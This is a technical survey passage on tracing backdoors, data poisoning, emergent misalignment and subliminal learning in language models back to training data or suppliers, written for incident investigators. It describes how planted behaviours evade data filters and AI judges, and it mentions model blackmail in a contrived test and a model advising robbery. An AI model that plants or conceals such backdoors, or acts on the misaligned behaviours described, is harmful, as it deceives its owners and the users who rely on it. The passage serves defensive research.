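Hu, Hu and colleagues found that recalculating the scores after each removal often helps but takes more computation. Recalculating would not help with the five poisoned documents if the investigator recorded only whether the backdoor worked, because removing any one document first would score zero.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of examples to the usual sum. When choosing useful training data, the method also lowers the scores of examples that overlap with those already chosen. An investigator should leave out this penalty because it could make the remaining copies of a poisoned document rank lower.

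### Backdoors that look like ordinary features

Better tests can show which documents a behaviour depends on, but not whether anybody planted them. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, 2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet and left the labels correct. The trained model tended to classify other things as cats if they had a hat. A dataset could easily contain cats in hats without any attacker. ImageNet also has a natural trigger, since placing a tennis ball in an image can make a model classify the whole image as a tennis ball.

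Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no method can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. Existing defences assume, for example, that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in the model's internal activity, or that the trigger is small. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature is anything an example either has or lacks. To measure its strength, let g(k) be the model's average score for the given label on examples with the feature, after training on k other examples that have it. The strength is

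s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the effect of one more such example. The trigger must be stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples, when the model trains on a chosen fraction of them. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a more effective trigger itself.

The method has four steps.

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small image classifiers for each experiment.
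2. For every pair of training images, estimate how much the presence of one affects the model's output on the other.
3. Search for a group of images that strongly support one another. Finding the best group is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known for all cases, so the search starts from random groups and swaps images in and out while this improves the result. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
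4. Remove the images that appear most often in the resulting groups, and retrain.

In eight experiments on CIFAR-10, the repaired models classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, compared with 11% to 76% before repair. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. The method is better suited to repairing a model than to identifying which images were poisoned. In three of the experiments, it removed 10% of the images when only 1.5% were poisoned, so at least 85% of the removed images were clean.

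Redundancy can also hide poisoned images when their effects are estimated from models trained on random subsets of the data. In an experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues, 5% of the images were poisoned. A random half of the dataset still contained far more poison than the backdoor needed, so adding one more poisoned image had almost no effect. Because the researchers knew which images were poisoned, they could score how well the estimated effects separated those images from clean ones. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the score was 60.9 when each model trained on a random half of the data and 99.3 when each trained on only 30%.

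After an incident, an investigator can see from the logged input which behaviour to explain, and does not need this method's assumption about the strongest feature. But finding the documents that caused the behaviour does not prove that anyone planted them. For example, the training pairs that made OLMo 2 comply with harmful requests were real causes, but nobody had planted them. To show that somebody planted a document, an investigator needs evidence from outside the model, such as edit logs or an address that belongs to an attacker.

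### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses two constructions to prove that a dishonest company hired to train a classifier can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. The proofs rely on standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard.

One kind of backdoor adds a digital signature check to a finished classifier. A digital signature is a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier gives the attacker's answer when the input contains a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. Someone who can only query the classifier cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, and seeing some triggered inputs does not help them make new ones.

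The other hides the backdoor from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure, but chooses "random" numbers that contain a secret pattern. This backdoor is much less secure once used, because the attacker triggers it by adding the same secret key to any input. Anyone who sees a triggered input beside the original can subtract one from the other to recover the key.

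Neither construction uses poisoned documents, so finding none in the corpus does not prove that the model is safe. But the proofs do not show that an attacker can plant untraceable documents. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

A triggering input also helps the owner, because undetectability protects a backdoor only from people who have never seen it work. The owner can retrain on the same corpus, using trusted code and new random numbers, and try the logged input again. The random numbers should be new because the original ones may contain the backdoor. If the backdoor returns, the documents are enough to cause it. If it doesn't return in several runs, the owner should suspect the training process.

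*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors installed through poisoned examples, where the trigger is a secret rule that the model learns only from examples labelled as triggering or not. It proves that if the attacker's training procedure can teach the model this rule, anyone else with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for an investigator with those examples to learn.

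Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models learned the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy from 10,000 triggered examples, and the defender's models reached 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both stayed near 50%, which is chance.

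An owner with one logged incident has far fewer examples than this. With 100 triggered examples, neither side exceeded 62% even on the easier rule. The owner can generate more examples by altering the logged input and checking how the model responds. Kaneko tried a similar approach on triggers that required several phrases to appear together. It worked for up to eight phrases, though it usually needed more examples than a defender with perfect labels did. The owner can use the recovered rule to search the corpus for documents that contain a trigger, but the rule alone does not identify the poisoned documents.

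## Dispositions and poisons that no single document reveals

Tracing the source of a disposition can work very well when the bad training examples are numerous and easy to recognise. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They asked it eight general questions 100 times each, and 18.7% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they gave harmful advice or expressed harmful aims. To find the cause, they ranked the 12,000 examples in several ways, and for each ranking they removed the top 6,000 and retrained the model.

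| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparing activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| AI judge | 97.3% | 0% |

Comparing activations caught slightly fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but left half as many misaligned answers, so some bad examples may matter more than others. Kowal and colleagues also had success with datasets that were half harmful, which is an easier case than most investigators will face. Even the judge removed 2.7% of the ordinary conversations by mistake, a rate far too high for searching a large corpus.

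### Emergent misalignment

The financial advice caused emergent misalignment, the same spread of harmful answers to unrelated questions that Reddy and colleagues traced to insecure code. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in GPT-4o in 2025. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it with incorrect advice on subjects from health to car maintenance in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). After training on the car advice, the model responded to a user who needed money quickly with advice to rob a bank.

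They trace this to a "toxic persona", a direction in GPT-4o's activations that existed before the fine-tuning. Adding this direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed the misalignment. On this account, the advice strengthens a character that the model had already learned from its pretraining text. An investigator could therefore look for causes in either pretraining or fine-tuning.

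In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated similar directions in open models. The top documents included many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. The documents came from a public substitute for the models' pretraining data, so the true sources may not have been among them.

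The fine-tuning examples are easier to test, but they are largely interchangeable. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B only on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered this only to about 40%, and removing a random 20% made almost no difference. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, caused as much misalignment as fine-tuning on the whole set.

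The scores were still informative. Models trained on the top-scoring tenth of the data gave misaligned answers about 20 percentage points more often than models trained on a random tenth, and the bottom tenth had the opposite effect. But the ranking depends on the model. Rankings from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Rankings from different models mostly had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice, and some correlations were negative for other subjects.

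An investigator can therefore identify the dataset that caused the misalignment by retraining without it. But when almost any few hundred of its examples would have been enough, there is no single set of responsible examples to find. The same was true of the five poisoned documents, any three of which were enough.

### When filtering does no better than chance

The researchers who ran the financial-advice experiment also tried to trace ordinary dispositions in OLMo 3, with much less success. They took the 7-billion-parameter model from before Ai2 turned it into an assistant and fine-tuned it on 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Ai2's data. They chose several behaviours that became more common, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold type and refusing requests.

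For each behaviour, removing the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest and then retraining generally worked no better than removing the same number at random, whichever method was used. Many of the behaviours also appeared after training only on coding problems or only on reasoning problems. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the training examples did not reduce the share of answers that used it.

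Refusal was the main exception. Removing the highest-ranked examples reduced it, and adding such examples to the coding-only data brought it back. Filtering also worked on OLMo 2, where the problem was a failure to refuse, so refusal may be easier to trace than most dispositions.

The researchers suggest that every fine-tuning example, even a coding problem, might teach the behaviour very slightly, or that fine-tuning might only bring out an assistant character the model had already learned, including these behaviours. They favour the second explanation because OLMo 3 had already trained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and instructions. When they gave the model from before fine-tuning the start of an assistant's answer, cut off just before the behaviour would appear, it usually produced the behaviour, except for refusing requests and validating feelings. For the other behaviours,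 an investigator who filters the fine-tuning data is probably searching the wrong stage of training.

Readers of the work disagreed on some points. One reader made a quick attempt to repeat the bold-type test and found that removing bold from the right examples did help. The reader also found bold in 69% of the earlier model's answers, compared with 29% in the original test, but warned that the repeat might contain errors. Another reader suspected that the relevant features are spread too thinly over the text for any filter to isolate them. The researchers agreed that their results do not apply to filtering pretraining data.

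### Replacing answers instead of removing them

A removal test can miss a cause because the remaining examples can still teach the same behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind avoided this problem by keeping every prompt and changing which model wrote the answers. They fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's data and measured three dispositions: date confusion (expressing doubt that the year is 2026), blackmail in a contrived test, and negative emotion when the researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong.

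Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from OLMo 3's own data. For 734 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo 3's removed the date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that led to role-play. Someone who had only removed these examples would have wrongly concluded that they weren't responsible for the behaviours.

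The replacement test traces a disposition to the model that supplied the answers, and sometimes to a fairly small group of examples. It did not work for Gemini's tendency to express negative emotion, which changed little with the source of the answers. Blackmail had many causes that were each enough to produce it, and it became more common when Gemini supplied the answers to just 89 of the 10,000 prompts.

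### Subliminal learning

A model can acquire a disposition from training data on an unrelated subject. In subliminal learning, a teacher model that has the disposition writes the data, and a student model acquires the disposition by training on it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised. The experimenters tell the teacher that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on these numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although the data never mentions cats.

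The effect is most reliable when the teacher and student come from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one explanation, in which telling the teacher to love cats has almost the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the numbers.

Nobody can read the trait in the numbers, but the dataset as a whole can identify it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, prove this for a teacher whose trait comes from a written instruction s*. If the original model receives some other instruction s, its average loss on the teacher's responses is

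loss(s) = H + D(s*, s).

H is the randomness in the teacher's own responses, which is the same for every s. D measures how much the response probabilities under s differ from those under s*, and it is zero only when they are identical. The teacher's real instruction, s*, therefore gives the lowest loss, and under mild conditions it is the only instruction that does. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data.

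A dataset can reveal what a single document cannot because weak clues add up. Suppose a cat-loving teacher puts a 7 in 12% of its sequences and an ordinary teacher puts one in 10%. If the two teachers are equally likely beforehand, guessing which one wrote a sequence from whether it contains a 7 is right at most 51% of the time. With 10,000 sequences from one teacher, the evidence typically favours the right answer by about a billion to one. Real documents contain more clues than one digit, and an owner who knows which documents came from the same supplier can combine the clues from all of them.

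Hu, Koyejo and Potts also built a method for finding the instruction. It first learns a set of vectors that has the same effect as the instruction, then has the model put those vectors into words and keeps the sentences that best explain the data. It identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard prompt-search methods never did. It also worked on data that had not changed the student, so finding a trait in a supplier's data does not prove that the data caused the model's behaviour.

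Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, compare several datasets from the same teacher. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on each dataset and measure how its weights change. The teacher's trait should change the weights by a similar amount every time, while the skills the datasets teach should vary. They then divide the average change in each direction by its variance, after allowing for correlations between directions.

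Suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 along a skill direction.

| Direction | Average change | Variance | Average divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 6 | 16 | 0.375 |

The skill dominates the average until the division makes the trait dominant. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction identified by the method suppressed the animal preference without harming task performance. Amplifying the direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which would let an investigator identify the trait. Egan and colleagues did not test backdoors, which may not change the weights as consistently.

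Both methods help trace a trait to a supplier rather than to a document. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can acquire a trait related to its teacher's, so the supplier's teacher may not have exactly the trait the owner has seen.

Another check uses less compute because it needs no training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, average a model's activations over a dataset, add that average to the activations of the model before fine-tuning, and see how its answers change. On one dataset, fine-tuning raised the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. The check predicted a rise to 22.0%, while a keyword search and an AI judge found nothing. For New York City, the check got the direction wrong, predicting a rise from 75.8% to 83.0% when the figure actually fell to 3.4%. The biased datasets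 contained no ordinary examples, and the researchers leave finding individual biased examples to future work.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack related to subliminal learning that works between different model families, which makes it a broader threat than one that requires a shared base model. A teacher model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom wrote short answers to everyday requests, such as a definition of an API. The answers look ordinary, but nearly every student model tested picked up the teacher's preference from them.

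The tests covered 11 defences that act on the data, including random removal of 10% of it. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target as its favourite after each of four of these defences. The judge had a full description of the attack, and the classifier had been trained on examples of the actual poison.

| Target | Random removal | Informed AI judge | Paraphrasing every answer | Trained classifier |
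|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

No defence worked consistently, although the classifier stopped the Stalin attack and paraphrasing greatly weakened the Reagan one. GPT-4.1 kept more of the preference after paraphrasing and still named Reagan 60% of the time. The word-count filters and AI judges flagged at most 6% of the poison, about the same share as in clean data. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so removing 6% left only poisoned examples.

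The attack's effect depends on the share of the dataset that is poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with a fixed number of documents. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. An owner may therefore be able to weaken the preference by adding clean data.

Draganov and colleagues also turned the attack into a backdoor, in which mentioning Reagan makes the model more likely to favour Catholicism. Half of the training examples were poisoned, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the effect. Asking a model direct questions exposed the simpler version of the attack in every test, but worked much less well on the backdoored version. It also raised a false alarm in 30% of tests on a clean model.

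It is unclear which features of the text carry the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different families learn similar associations between styles of wording and the target. Individual documents do contain some evidence of the poison. The researchers' classifier was right about 30% of the time when choosing among clean data and four kinds of poison, compared with 20% for guessing.

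A classifier that is only modestly better than chance is useless for showing that a particular document is poisoned, but it could be enough to identify a supplier's dataset. Suppose it assigns 30% of a supplier's documents to the correct class and 17.5% to each of the other four. Out of 1,000 documents, about 300 would be assigned to the correct class and about 175 to each of the others, a difference far too large to be chance if the errors are independent. Training such a classifier requires known examples of the poison. If the investigator has none, a more direct test is to retrain the model with each supplier's data left out in turn.

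### Planted responses that never occur in the corpus

In the folder incident, the owner could start by searching the corpus for the address in the agent's command. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) show that such a search can find nothing. They trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The models learned a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the corpus.

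Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained a model on it. The secret response is a random series of tokens, and the test checks whether each token is among the model's top 20 predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a model that had never seen the data would pass by luck about once in 2,457 tokens. The chance of passing five times in a row is about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁶. Using several secrets on the largest model, they got a result that would occur by chance with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵.

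The poison is hard to connect with the response by reading, but it isn't hard to notice, because it looks like gibberish. A standard quality classifier rejected all of it. Gradient scoring may reveal the connection, because the researchers chose the poison so that training on it would change the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret itself. Hammoudeh and Lowd's GAS method ranks documents by this kind of similarity, so it should rank the poison highly, though an experiment would have to confirm that.

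The same technique could help with supplier records. If each supplier put a different harmless secret in its data before delivery, an owner could later test which suppliers' data a model was trained on. The test would not show whether that data caused a particular backdoor.

### Harmless facts that combine

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues described inductive backdoors, in which a model learns a trigger and a behaviour by generalising from examples that need not contain either. Suppose the training examples show an assistant that is very generous on Mondays, slightly less generous on Tuesdays, and less generous still on Wednesdays and Thursdays. A model that extends the pattern might treat users badly on Fridays. An investigator who searched the corpus for Fridays or for bad treatment would find none of these examples.

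Betley and colleagues also found that training on facts about Adolf Hitler can make a model adopt a Hitler persona. Each fact can be harmless on its own, because the combination points to a person. If ten independent facts are each true of one person in ten, then on average fewer than one of 8 billion people would match all ten. With any one fact removed, about eight people would match, but if Hitler is the only famous one, the model may still adopt his persona.

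These sources are easier to read once the investigator knows what to look for. An AI judge caught every poisoned example in the Hitler dataset, and in another that used Israeli dishes, when Draganov and colleagues gave it a description of the attack. A filter based on word counts caught all of the Hitler examples but none of the dish examples. After an incident, the owner knows the behaviour, so they can give the judge at least part of that description.

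Tracing to a supplier works if one supplier delivered all the facts. If two suppliers delivered five each, either set alone would fit about 80,000 people. Retraining with either supplier's data left out would probably remove the persona, so both suppliers would look responsible. Training on either supplier's data alone would make both look innocent. Both results would be correct, because the behaviour needs the two sets together, but they would not show whether the suppliers had cooperated or whether anyone had meant the facts to be combined.
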